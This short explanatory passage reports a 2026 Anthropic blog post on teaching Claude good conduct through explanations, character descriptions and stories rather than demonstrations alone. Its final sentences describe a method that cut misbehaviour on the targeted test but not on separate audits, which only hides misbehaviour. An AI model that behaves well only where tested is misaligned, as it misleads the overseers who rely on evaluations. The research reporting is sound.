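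In May 2026, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog reported that demonstrations of the desired behaviour were often not enough. Anthropic's researchers had better results when they taught Claude to explain why some actions are better than others, or trained it on richer descriptions of its character. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably also improved its behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the training material, as did training on simple conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma.

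Training on stories and explanations is still partly imitation, because the model learns from them as examples, but they also give reasons that can apply to situations no demonstrator has faced. The same post describes a training method that reduced misbehaviour on the test it targeted but not on separate automated audits. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.
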